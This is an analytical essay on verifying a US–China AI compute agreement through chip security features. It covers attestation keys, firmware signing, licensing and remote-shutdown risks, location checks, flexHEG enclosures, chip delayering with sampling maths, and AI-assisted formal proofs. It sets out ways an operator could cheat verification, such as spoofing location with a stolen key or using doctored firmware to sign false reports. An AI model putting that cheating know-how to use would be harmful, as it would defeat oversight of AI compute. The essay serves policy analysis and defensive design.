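Baker and colleagues give six reasons to doubt the security features in AI chips, and only some of them involve keys. One is the industry's mixed track record. Lone researchers with small budgets have repeatedly got past leading companies' protections, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Another is poor security practice. Hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and Nvidia's AI chips lacked a separate area reserved for security functions, though many of the experts interviewed thought one would help. Companies could fix both problems if they cared enough, and there is some precedent, as iPhones were once easy to break into and are now much harder.

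The other four difficulties are inherent in the task. Security competes with speed and early release, and customers pay for speed. The inspecting state may distrust the companies that design and make the chip, as well as the people who control the building. A flaw in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired once the chip has left the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, but they don't rule out that today's versions are good enough.

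Attestation could still serve as one layer among several, but no rearrangement of keys could make the chip's word sufficient by itself.

### Five partial remedies

Several changes would reduce reliance on Nvidia, but they all assume that the start-up circuitry works as described, which only an inspection for hidden circuits could confirm.

The easiest option is to check certificates without contacting the vendor. Nvidia already offers a tool that runs the check on the customer's own machines, but according to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, it still fetches reference values and certificate status from the company's cloud. Intel sells a separate checking service with a local option that has the same dependence. Another product stores copies of this data locally for sites with no outside connection, but access requires an agreement with Nvidia, according to the company's *Customer-Managed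 Attestation*. Under a treaty, Nvidia could give both governments a full set of values at the start. This would remove the fear that the check itself could disclose a location, and Nvidia could no longer block a check by refusing service. It would not protect against a tracker hidden elsewhere in the chip, or against false certificates, because the stored values would still come from Nvidia. As Nertney warns, stored data also goes out of date, so a chip whose certificate Nvidia cancelled last week might still pass.

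Freezing the firmware is almost as simple. The two governments approve one version and nobody changes it. For chips in China, this removes most of the fear of a harmful future update, and Beijing could largely do it alone by declining updates. Freezing doesn't help Beijing inspect chips in America, because an American operator could load a doctored version and Nvidia could vouch for it as the approved one. Freezing also leaves in place any flaws researchers find later. If they keep finding dozens a year, a frozen chip will become steadily easier to cheat with, and its owner will have years to learn how to exploit those flaws.

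Current Nvidia chips require only Nvidia's signature on firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be feasible to transfer the vendor's authority to approve firmware to the inspecting state by revoking the old key. Beijing would presumably like that for chips in Texas, but for chips in China it would give Washington sole control of the firmware, which Beijing already fears. Requiring signatures from both governments would avoid this. Firmware could still be repaired, but neither government could install a harmful update alone, including one that leaked data or shut down the chip.

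A government's signature on firmware provides little assurance if the government hasn't read the code. Nvidia would have to disclose firmware that it now encrypts. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study listed by IBM Research, describes the system containing that firmware as proprietary, very complex and hard to inspect. The reference values would also have to be open to inspection. Baker and colleagues propose that the two governments produce them together by simulating a compliant start-up on hardware that keeps each side's data private. Even then, Nvidia could certify a chip that doesn't exist. Joint signing would also let either government block a security fix, so a political dispute could leave a known vulnerability unpatched for months.

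A modified form of owner-installed keys addresses the problem of chips that don't exist. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that owns a server issues its own certificate for the machine's unique identity number, and anyone checking a report looks for that certificate as well as the vendor's. The extra check added about five milliseconds in tests on Intel systems. The aim is to show that a machine sits in a well-guarded building, so the design assumes that the owner won't attack its own hardware. An agreement can't rely on that assumption, but the inspecting state could issue the certificate instead, during a visit, and afterwards accept reports only from chips its inspectors had seen.

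Inspectors would need to record the chip's public key as well as its identity number, because a colluding vendor could certify a second key under the same number. Even that fails if someone kept a copy of the secret key. The strongest approach would be to have the chip generate a new key in front of both governments, which today's fused identity keys don't allow. This would remove one source of false certificates and the fear that Washington holds a copy of the key, but doctored firmware could still use the new key to sign a false report.

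Key revocation cancels a key that has leaked or that one side no longer trusts. When the vendor adds a chip's certificate to its revocation list, reports from that chip no longer pass verification. This limits the damage from false certificates, but only after somebody has noticed the theft. If the chip allowed it, the two governments could also revoke Nvidia's firmware-signing key. That would end the fear of a harmful update from the company, but the governments would still have to decide who should sign firmware fixes.

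Revocation can also worsen the fear of a remote shutdown. Nvidia now controls the list of revoked certificates, and its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that a user whose chip has a revoked certificate stop using the device or software and get a replacement. That is sensible advice for an ordinary customer, but if an agreement allowed only chips with valid certificates to run, whoever controlled the list could shut down a data centre by adding its chips' certificates. Requiring both governments to consent to each revocation wouldn't solve this, because a state caught cheating would refuse. It would be better to let either government exclude a chip from the evidence without stopping it from running.

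## Separating measurement from remote disablement

Every function a vendor might build for verification raises the choice between doubting a chip's reports and stopping the chip. Four functions cover most of the range, from only responding to queries to letting someone abroad destroy the chip.

| Function | What enters the chip | What leaves it | What a foreign government gains |
|---|---|---|---|
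| Reporting on request | A random number | One signed report | Evidence, at moments it chooses |
| Reporting continuously | Nothing, or a regular signal | A stream of signed reports | Evidence, plus a picture of how the data centre works |
| Refusing to run without a current licence | A signed licence with an expiry date | Usually a report, sent to earn the renewal | The power to stop chips by doing nothing |
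| Permanent shutdown | A signed command, or nothing if the trigger is built in | Nothing | The power to destroy the chips, once |

Reporting on request is the mildest form, because the operator sees each request arrive and can refuse it. Refusing has political consequences, but the chips keep working. Continuous reporting gives a foreign government no more control over the chips, but it reveals more. If Washington could watch the load on 100,000 Chinese chips hour by hour, it would know when a big training run started, when it crashed and roughly when to expect a new model.

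Licensing is a bigger step than it looks, because a chip stops working unless its licence is renewed. A hostile government could disable chips simply by withholding the next licence, whereas a shutdown command would have to reach the data centre. Disconnecting the data centre from outside networks would block the command, but it would also block licence renewals. The government could also delay a licence by a week and blame paperwork, or resume licensing as soon as the other side made a concession. That makes licensing more useful in a dispute than permanent shutdown, which works only once. At about $30,000 a chip, permanently disabling 100,000 chips would destroy $3 billion of equipment, which few governments would do lightly.

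### Why export control and treaty verification became entangled

Export control has to deal with owners who hide their chips, so a function meant to catch smugglers has to work without their consent. It is tempting to also disable any chip that stops responding.

A government that signs a treaty has agreed to be checked, so it counts against that government if its chips don't report. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a procedural violation in itself, without anything having to happen inside the chip.

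Researchers had practical reasons to treat the two together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres, because the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to monitor. They add that export controls make this easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. Baker and colleagues point out that checking how exported chips are used could replace bans on whole countries, which would let American companies sell more.

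The engineering also overlaps, because a device that can take the measurement needs only one more rule to disable the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a device that could confirm a chip's approximate location, and could also stop the chip from operating if it cannot show that it is near a trusted landmark.

### The Chip Security Act

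The Chip Security Act, which Senator Cotton proposed in May 2025, is purely an export-control measure. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that every covered chip sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been ...". The duty applies "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law.

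The definition of a mechanism is broad, covering software, firmware, hardware and physical measures such as "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Company attestations and location signals would also qualify, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). One mechanism is enough, and Commerce chooses which, so the act might never put a location function into a chip. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator could move chips before the auditors arrive. The clause requires verification and doesn't mention disabling anything. But a suspicious official in Beijing would notice that it doesn't by itself forbid a mechanism that does both.

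The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. If Foster is right, the CAC's 2025 description of the tracking technology as mature was more accurate than the American industry's public position.

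By early December 2026 the act was close to becoming law. Its supporters wanted to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last approval they needed came on 3 December from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted that Scott had not signalled support for the bills before. A few days later Senator Jim Banks described export-control measures, including Cotton's, as "baked into that bill", according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026),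 was still an unnumbered draft on 8 December, so none of these measures was law yet.

Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The newest chips Washington wants to track would then be in other countries, and it would track them to keep them out of China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". If American negotiators later asked Beijing to accept location reports as a neutral confidence-building measure, they would have to explain away that history or offer to amend the tracking mandate.

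### What location checks can show

In 2025, without waiting for Congress, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, free software for monitoring large numbers of chips. The customer installs a small program on each server, which collects data on power use, temperature, errors and configuration and sends it to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia has published the program's code and describes it as read-only, meaning it can't change the machine's settings. Blackwell chips and their successors, Vera Rubin, also sign measurements of their own firmware, which Nvidia's attestation service checks daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence reports continuously but does nothing else. When it announced the service, Nvidia repeated its denials from the H20 dispute.

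The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers, and is about as accurate as looking up the location of an internet address, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within a millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. Someone cheating can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make a distant chip answer faster than the signal travels. Using several servers in known places narrows down where the chip could be.

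In practice, cables take detours and equipment adds delays, so location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to distinguish a declared data centre from an undeclared one in the next suburb, and a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or what for. Scher and Thiergart warn that the check can also be faked, because a computer in the permitted place could answer with a stolen chip key while the chip works somewhere else.

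Supporters of location checks count their vagueness as an advantage for the inspected state, since a check can reveal only a general area without letting anybody into the building. That is true in Shanghai, but in the Gobi Desert there may be only one large building within 20 miles, and a satellite photograph would identify it. Accuracy also falls with distance from the servers used for the check, so the two governments would have to agree on who would run trusted servers inside China.

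On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The neoclouds will use it to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News found no start date or penalty for refusing in the announcement, and nothing on whether the department would get data outside audits. Nvidia also announced a national security team that will work with the American intelligence community.

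Within about a year, an optional maintenance tool became a condition of purchase for a whole class of foreign customers, to help enforce American law. Nvidia may have had good reasons, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December that smugglers are getting its chips into China. But Beijing could fairly conclude that a vendor's promise to keep a feature voluntary holds only until the vendor changes its policy. The tool would be of little use inside China anyway, because it can monitor the older generation of chips, which includes the H20 and H200, but can't attest to them, and the Overwatch Act would keep Blackwell chips out.

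### Designs that report but cannot stop the chip

A firmer limit has to be built into the design. Report-only firmware can produce reports but has no code that lets an outside message stop or slow the chip. The inspecting state still has to send a random number to prove that a report is fresh, and this could be a weakness because a random number looks just like an encrypted command. If a hidden circuit were built to stop the chip when it received one particular value, Washington could stop every chip with that circuit by sending the value as a routine request.

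The two governments could prevent this with a hash commitment:

1. Washington picks a number and sends Beijing only its fingerprint.
2. Beijing picks a number of its own and sends it to Washington.
3. Washington reveals its number, and Beijing checks it against the fingerprint.
4. The chip receives a hash of the two numbers combined.

Washington can't steer the result, because it must fix its number before it sees Beijing's. It could keep abandoning the exchange and trying again, but Beijing would notice. Beijing can't prepare a report in advance, because it doesn't know Washington's number until step 3.

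A stricter design has no inbound channel for verification. The chip sends its reports on a schedule through a one-way link, such as an optical cable with a light source at the data centre's end and only a sensor at the other. The verification system then can't carry a shutdown command, whatever the firmware contains. However, the evidence is weaker. Without a random number from outside, the inspecting state has to rely on the chip's own clock and a running count to know that a report is new. Location checks become impossible because they require timing the chip's reply to a query. A chip that serves customers also still receives text from outside users, any of which could contain a trigger for a hidden circuit.

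Some agreements might still require licences, because a chip that runs nothing without one can't do undeclared work. The inspected state could then issue the licences itself. In a Chinese data centre, a licensing chip under Beijing's control would grant each job a short-term licence and add an entry to a log. Every entry would include a hash of the previous one, so that nobody could delete or alter an entry unnoticed. Washington would receive a copy of the log and compare every licence with the declared jobs, but it could not refuse a licence.

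This works only if no step depends on a reply from Washington. If the AI chips needed confirmation that the log had arrived, Washington could stop them by withholding it. The trust problem also moves to the licensing chip. If Beijing could copy the chip's key, it could issue unrecorded licences, so Washington would need to be sure that the key existed only inside sealed devices that both sides had examined. Beijing would want several of these devices, since a data centre that relied on a single licensing chip would stop when that chip broke.

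All of these designs assume that no hidden shutdown function lies beneath the firmware, which only an inspection of the chip could show.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues, whose work the British research agency ARIA commissioned, propose the most ambitious sealed device of this kind. They would put each AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, read the data and instructions passing in both directions, and encrypt and sign what leaves. They call the combination a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

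The guarantee processor would ideally be open source, so both governments could study the design themselves rather than rely on a vendor's claims. They would also have to monitor its manufacture. Processors in different enclosures could pool their records into a single statement. Under the example rule, an operator with 30,000 of these chips could prove that a 60-day run stayed below 10²⁶ operations without revealing the exact figure.

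If anyone tries to open the enclosure, a tamper circuit wipes the secret keys and, optionally, blows microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This addresses the fear of permanent shutdown well, because only something that happens on site can make the hardware destroy itself. Operators would still worry that an earthquake or a technician's mistake could trigger the circuit.

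The guarantee processor can verify claims without enforcing anything, or its firmware can apply rules to the AI chip, such as refusing a large computation without a valid licence. The power to set those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states (a minimum number that must agree). The same device could therefore be a harmless meter or a way for foreign governments to disable the chip, depending on who holds the keys and what rules they load.

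Petrie and colleagues propose that guarantee processors could be required to install a firmware update regularly, perhaps every three months, to keep security fixes and rules current, and would otherwise block the AI chip from operating. This requirement is in effect a licence, because whoever can withhold the update can stop the chips within three months without touching the tamper circuit. The interval is adjustable, so whoever controls the rules could shorten it in a crisis.

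Sharing control among several states gives limited protection against abuse. If *n* states share control and *k* of them must sign each update, forcing a harmful update on everyone takes *k* states, while blocking an update takes *n* − *k* + 1. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier. If only the United States and China share control, requiring both signatures lets either state stop the chips by refusing to sign, while requiring one lets either impose an update. Five states with a quorum of three would be safer because each abuse would take three states, but Beijing would care which other three states were included.

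A simpler option would be to let chips keep running when they miss a firmware update. Each chip's reports would give its firmware version, so the inspecting state could decide how far to believe them. Known flaws would stay unpatched for longer and automatic enforcement would be lost, but the design can produce evidence without compulsory updates.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the idea is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues expect much of the push to develop the technology to come from demand for better protection of AI models and from American export controls. That would create a political difficulty, because hardware meant to reassure Beijing would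 have been developed partly to keep chips away from it.

### A breakdown in relations with 100,000 chips at stake

Suppose a Chinese data centre runs 100,000 American chips, each of which needs a new licence from Washington every 90 days, and Washington stops renewing the licences during a crisis. If the renewal dates are evenly spread, about 1,100 chips stop every day until all of them have stopped after 90 days. If the licences all expire on the same date, all the chips stop on that date. Either way, Beijing has at most 90 days to give in, find other chips or break the licensing system. Beijing would know this before any crisis, which could weaken its bargaining position even in disputes unrelated to AI.

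Under report-only rules, Washington can do nothing to the chips. If Beijing withheld its reports, Washington would lose its evidence but would know the reports were missing. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second assumed in the example rule, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the limit of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. With daily reports, Washington would notice a missing report almost immediately and have about four weeks before a new run could cross the limit, or less if Beijing had already secretly started one. With monthly reports, the run could finish before Washington knew that a report was late.

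The 90-day licences wouldn't prevent that violation either. With evenly spread renewals, the shrinking cluster would still do 45 full days' worth of work over the 90 days, and a run that used every remaining chip would cross the limit on about day 36. Only licences shorter than 58 days would stop it, and the shorter they are, the more leverage they give Washington over the data centre's other work.

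In a reciprocal agreement, Beijing would also control licences for American data centres. Congress would be very unlikely to let the Chinese government stop 100,000 chips in Texas by failing to send a message, so Washington would find it hard to ask Beijing to accept the same arrangement.

### Whether evidence is enough without enforcement

Critics of report-only designs can reply that verification is ineffective without enforcement. Petrie and colleagues make a serious case for building enforcement into hardware because it could work where deterrence fails, against terrorists who don't care about punishment and states strong enough to resist it. Terrorists are a reason to guard against smuggling, which each government can do separately. The argument about powerful states is weaker than it looks, because a country that can withstand sanctions can probably also make its own chips, which no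 American licence controls, and it has years of physical access to the American ones.

Scher and Thiergart separate enforcement from verification, which is typically meant to detect violations. Arms control has mostly worked that way. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can't switch off a reactor, but they report to the agency's board, which can refer a country to the UN Security Council. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty didn't allow one. Washington pressed the complaint for six years until Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

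Detection has also failed to stop a country from building nuclear weapons. The IAEA referred North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Time is the harder problem for AI, because these disputes lasted for years and 100,000 chips could cross the example limit in a month. The governments would have to settle their responses in advance. The quickest response is for the other country to resume its own training, which it could do the same day. That should deter cheating as long as neither side expects a few weeks' head start to be decisive. If one side did expect that, daily reports might come too late to deter it, and a licence with weeks left to run might also expire too late.

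## Inspecting chips and code for hidden functions

Joint signing keys and report-only firmware both depend on the underlying circuit doing what its maker describes. With American chips, Beijing would want its own inspectors to check that. In principle, they could examine the firmware's source code, the circuit design, finished chips, and the factory that makes them.

### Code, designs and factories

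A compiler turns the source code that engineers write into a binary, the instructions the chip runs. Inspectors who have read every line of the source code still don't know whether the binary came from it. They can compile the code themselves and compare the results, but only if the vendor's build process gives the same output every time. Baker and colleagues also point out that firmware computes its own fingerprint when the chip starts, so malicious firmware might report a clean one. Inspectors may therefore have to open some chips and read the firmware, or at least the small program that runs first, from the memory that stores it.

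Circuit designs raise a similar problem. Engineers describe a circuit in a hardware description language, and software converts the description into a list of components and connections, and then into a layout, the pattern of shapes that the factory prints on silicon. Inspectors with the full description could search it for functions with no good reason to be there, but they would also have to show that the layout came from that description. They can't simply rerun the conversion and compare the results, because the software may produce a different layout each time, and converting a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to a design description as an open research problem. They also warn that a vendor could include a well-known open-source root of trust in the chip as a decoy, without properly connecting it to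 anything.

A chip that matched its design exactly could still have a backdoor, because the design itself could contain one, as the published specification of Dual_EC_DRBG did.

Stationing inspectors in the factory is the only option that could cover every chip instead of a sample. But it covers only chips made while the inspectors are there, and they would need to know the normal process well enough to notice a departure from it. Manufacturers protect that knowledge more closely than anything else. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips mostly in Taiwan, and Taiwan's government would probably reject a plan to station Chinese government inspectors in TSMC's most advanced plants before the US government had to consider it.

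### Taking a chip apart

Beijing does not need permission to examine finished chips that Chinese companies have bought. In a method called delayering, a laboratory removes the packaging, photographs the top layer of the chip with a scanning electron microscope, strips that layer off, photographs the next one, and so on down to the transistors. This destroys the chip, but software can then work out the circuit from the pictures. Companies already use delayering to find manufacturing faults and to gather evidence for patent lawsuits.

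*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that inspecting finished chips can't establish that the most advanced ones are trustworthy. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to photograph them all without destroying the chip. It isn't clear that a laboratory could map a whole chip even by destroying it. Nobody has a way to prove that two chips are identical either, so a government could take dozens apart, find nothing, and still have a backdoor in the ones it kept. The report concludes that the two sides would have to build such chips together, with both watching the design and manufacture.

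Laboratories can reliably photograph much simpler chips with a single layer and larger features. A government could insist on chips it can check, but they would be slower, and the loss of speed would be greatest for AI chips and the equipment that connects them, whose performance has improved most in recent years. Harack and colleagues therefore think a verification scheme must either solve the problem of producing chips cooperatively or avoid relying on advanced chips.

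Trade secrets are the main obstacle to building chips together. TSMC and Nvidia stay ahead of their competitors partly because of these secrets, and joint verification could expose them. Their home governments would treat the loss as a threat to the economy and perhaps to military security. The governments could put verification functions into the fastest chips if there were a way to monitor production without learning the secrets, but no such method exists yet.

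Baker and colleagues are less worried about disclosure. They note that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design information for leading AI chips, so handing it over might do less harm than it seems. I doubt this would persuade Washington, whose export controls are meant to stop China from making such chips. Knowing a chip's design is also very different from knowing how to manufacture it.

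They also think scanning could be much faster than it sounds. To photograph a chip with 100 layers, a laboratory could take 100 copies, strip each one down to a different layer, and photograph all the layers at once. It could also process many sampled chips at the same time and divide each layer among many electron beams. Some machines that draw patterns for chipmaking already use 260,000 beams. These methods would require more equipment and destroy more chips. A cheaper option is to scan only the parts that matter most, such as the security module that holds the secret key, but that would miss a tracker hidden elsewhere on the chip.

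Analysts who photograph a chip quickly may still miss a malicious change, which can be as small as a few logic gates, an added capacitor, or a slight difference in how the factory treated the silicon. Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that targeted delayering may find even changes that work through stored charge instead of ordinary logic.

### How many chips would have to be destroyed

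Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips in a data centre have been altered and inspectors pick *n* of them at random. Each pick has a 1 − *f* chance of being clean, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered, inspecting a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. At $30,000 a chip, the sample would cost $9 million, which either government could easily afford.

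If only 10 chips out of 100,000 are altered, the same 300 samples have about a 3% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 26,000 samples. The formula gives roughly 30,000 because it assumes each chip is returned to the pile after testing, when in fact it is destroyed. Inspectors would destroy $780 million worth of chips, more than a quarter of those in the data centre, and still have a 5% chance of missing all ten altered ones.

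These figures assume that a scan always exposes an altered chip. That isn't true if inspectors take the shortcut of stripping each copy to a different layer. The shortcut works well for mapping a design that all the chips share, but it is poor at finding a few altered ones because inspectors see only one layer of each chip. If the alteration affects 5 layers out of 100, they would detect a given altered chip only 5% of the time. With 1% of chips altered, a sample of 300 would then catch one about 14% of the time, and 95% confidence would take about 6,000 samples.

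The inspectors also have to choose the chips themselves, from those already installed, or the vendor will hand over chips without hidden functions. They then have to make sure nobody swaps the chips that weren't inspected. Harack and colleagues mention the simple method of sticking glitter on each chip and photographing the random pattern. The inspecting state could also send signals every few seconds that only the original hardware can answer, provided nobody has copied its key.

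### Backdoors that need many chips and backdoors that need one

Harack and colleagues observe that random inspection works well against cheating that requires many altered chips but hardly at all against cheating that requires one.

Under-reporting requires altering many chips. The American operator that trains for 97 days and reports 60 has to hide about 38% of the operations. It would need to alter at least 38% of its chips, even if the altered ones reported no work at all, which would look odd. Ten randomly sampled chips would include at least one altered chip more than 99% of the time. Forging attestations also requires many altered chips if each chip can falsify only its own data. So does a lasting shutdown of a whole data centre, although a few failed chips could interrupt a training run until technicians replaced them.

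Stealing data may take only one altered chip. The chips in a pod, a group that works as a single unit, exchange unencrypted data, and one altered chip among them could give an outsider access to all of it. One chip is also enough to reveal a building's location. If one chip in 100,000 is altered, inspecting a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 95% would require inspecting 95,000 chips, and inspection destroys them.

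Sampling is therefore better at showing Beijing that American data-centre operators report honestly than at protecting Chinese data centres from espionage. Unfortunately, Beijing would need American permission to remove chips from working machines in the United States and destroy them, while in China it can take apart as many chips as it likes.

Altering only a few chips isn't easy, because factories print chips from masks, and every chip from one set of masks has the same circuit. But a government could pay for a second set, and a single silicon wafer printed with it would yield dozens of altered chips. If a vendor instead put the backdoor into the standard design, every chip would contain it, including any sampled for inspection, and detection would depend only on whether the analysts recognized it.

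No scan of a chip can reveal that Nvidia has signed a false certificate or might later sign a harmful update. Both risks come from Nvidia's control of its signing keys, so they remain even if the chip has no hidden functions.

### Proofs about firmware

Formal verification mathematically proves that a program has a stated property for every permitted input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. In 2025 Baker and colleagues described it as laborious and hard to apply to complex software, and thought that AI might help. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Claude model has since proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

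The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that try to crash a library by feeding it many varied inputs. Anthropic turned each test into a mathematical statement that the compiled program would finish normally, with no crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote the proofs, and a separate program called Rocq checked them. The work covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) ("Anthropic develops a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI") reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

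Beijing could check this kind of proof without trusting Claude or Anthropic, because Chinese experts could run the checker on their own computers, and a false proof would fail. The proofs cover the compiled binary, so nobody has to show that a compiler translated the source code faithfully. Anthropic worked with programs for RISC-V, an open processor design, and Nvidia uses RISC-V processors inside its chips to run firmware. Nvidia would still have to hand over the firmware unencrypted.

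A program that never crashes can still contain a backdoor. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that now that AI has made proofs easy to produce, the hard part is the specification, the exact statement of what the program must do. For a treaty, the specification might require that no outside message can stop the chip and that the logged number of operations equals the number performed. American and Chinese negotiators would have to agree on every definition in the specification. The proof would not cover any property they forgot to include.

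Anthropic's proofs also cover only single-threaded programs, which run one stream of instructions at a time, while the firmware of an AI chip has to coordinate many processors at once. Proving the properties that a treaty needs would be considerably harder than what Claude has done, but recent progress has been fast enough that it is risky to assume such proofs will remain infeasible.

A bigger limitation is that every such proof assumes the processor follows its published instructions. Even if the proof is valid, a hidden circuit could stop the chip when it receives a particular number. The proof can still narrow the search, because inspectors who trust the firmware can concentrate their scanning on the circuits that run it, the memory that stores it, and any other circuit that could override it.

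### Foreign technology admitted on conditions

Governments have often used technology from countries they distrust without establishing that it had no hidden functions. Three Chinese cases and a British one show what they asked for instead.

#### Jintide

Jintide, a server processor built around Intel's Xeon cores, is the closest precedent for American chips under Chinese supervision. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Montage Technology developed it with Intel, and the package includes encryption that Chinese authorities approve, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel-Tsinghua Jintide Xeon Processor* (2019).

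Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Jintide*, a presentation by its developers, begin from the premise that it is "impossible to prove if a chip is secure". So they don't try. Instead, they surround the Intel cores with Chinese-designed chips that watch what the cores do:

1. For about 100 microseconds at a time, the tracing chips record everything that passes between the processor and its memory or other devices, along with the processor's state at the start and end.
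2. A checking chip replays the same instructions according to Intel's published manual.
3. If the real processor changed its memory or state in a way that the replay did not, the system reports it. It ignores differences that do no harm, such as an extra read from memory.

In one demonstration, the developers imitated an attack in which the processor secretly saves an encryption key in an undocumented register. The replay's result differed from the real processor's, which exposed the attack.

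Constant checking would slow the machine too much, so Jintide takes samples. Sampling once every ten seconds reduces performance by about 1% and has a 0.002% chance of detecting an attack on a single processor. By the sampling formula, the chance rises to 99.8% if the attack affects 300,000 processors, but is only about 0.02% if it affects ten. *Jintide* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2021), a later journal article, therefore recommends the system for large clusters and for "pervasive" problems.

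The percentages also apply only to attacks that the system can recognise, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no set of rules can detect every attack. A hidden shutdown function does nothing until someone triggers it, so replaying normal work would not reveal it beforehand. Jintide is therefore much better suited to catching daily data theft than a shutdown function reserved for a crisis.

Neither account reports finding a real backdoor in an Intel processor. TechRadar's *Intel and AMD shouldn’t panic yet* noted that Jintide went into mass production, and Montage later released versions with newer Xeon cores. Acceptance has lasted in the commercial market but has been weaker in government. The list of approved processors that Chinese authorities published in December 2023 included none from Intel.

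The design wouldn't work unchanged on AI chips, because replay depends on a complete public manual and on the processor giving the same result each time, and Nvidia doesn't fully document the instructions its chips run. But the principle would still apply, and would give Beijing protection that it controls itself.

#### China's trusted-computing module

Beijing chose to replace the foreign security chips in ordinary computers. An industry group led by American companies wrote the standard for the international version, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores secret keys and records fingerprints of the software a computer loads at startup. China restricted foreign encryption products, so manufacturers often sold computers there with the TPM missing or switched off. In 2007 the Chinese encryption regulator published its own standard, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which does much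 the same job with Chinese encryption methods.

No one carried out an inspection, so there was no finding. The Chinese and international approaches later moved closer together. The next version of the international standard, TPM 2.0, let manufacturers choose among encryption methods, including the Chinese ones, and Chinese companies began making chips that followed it. That arrangement has lasted longer than the others, probably because neither side had to trust the other's chip. China could use the international design while making its own chips and choosing its own encryption methods.

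An AI chip might likewise have a socket for a security module from each government. However, a module records only what the main processor sends it. A Chinese module next to an American processor could prove that nobody in Washington held the module's keys, but not that the processor was sending it accurate data.

#### Windows for the Chinese government

From 2003, Microsoft let Chinese officials examine the source code of Windows. The government's procurement centre still excluded Windows 8 from new official computers in 2014, the year after the Snowden leaks. Microsoft then formed a joint venture with a state-owned defence electronics company, China Electronics Technology Group, and in 2017 announced a special edition of Windows 10 for government customers. These customers could remove features they didn't need, control updates and the data Windows sends back to Microsoft, and use their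 own encryption.

The Chinese government never published what its reviewers found in the code. Its conditions suggest that it cared more about control than about reading the source, since it had already been able to read it for more than a decade. Two of those conditions covered outgoing data and harmful updates, which Beijing later raised as fears about the H20.

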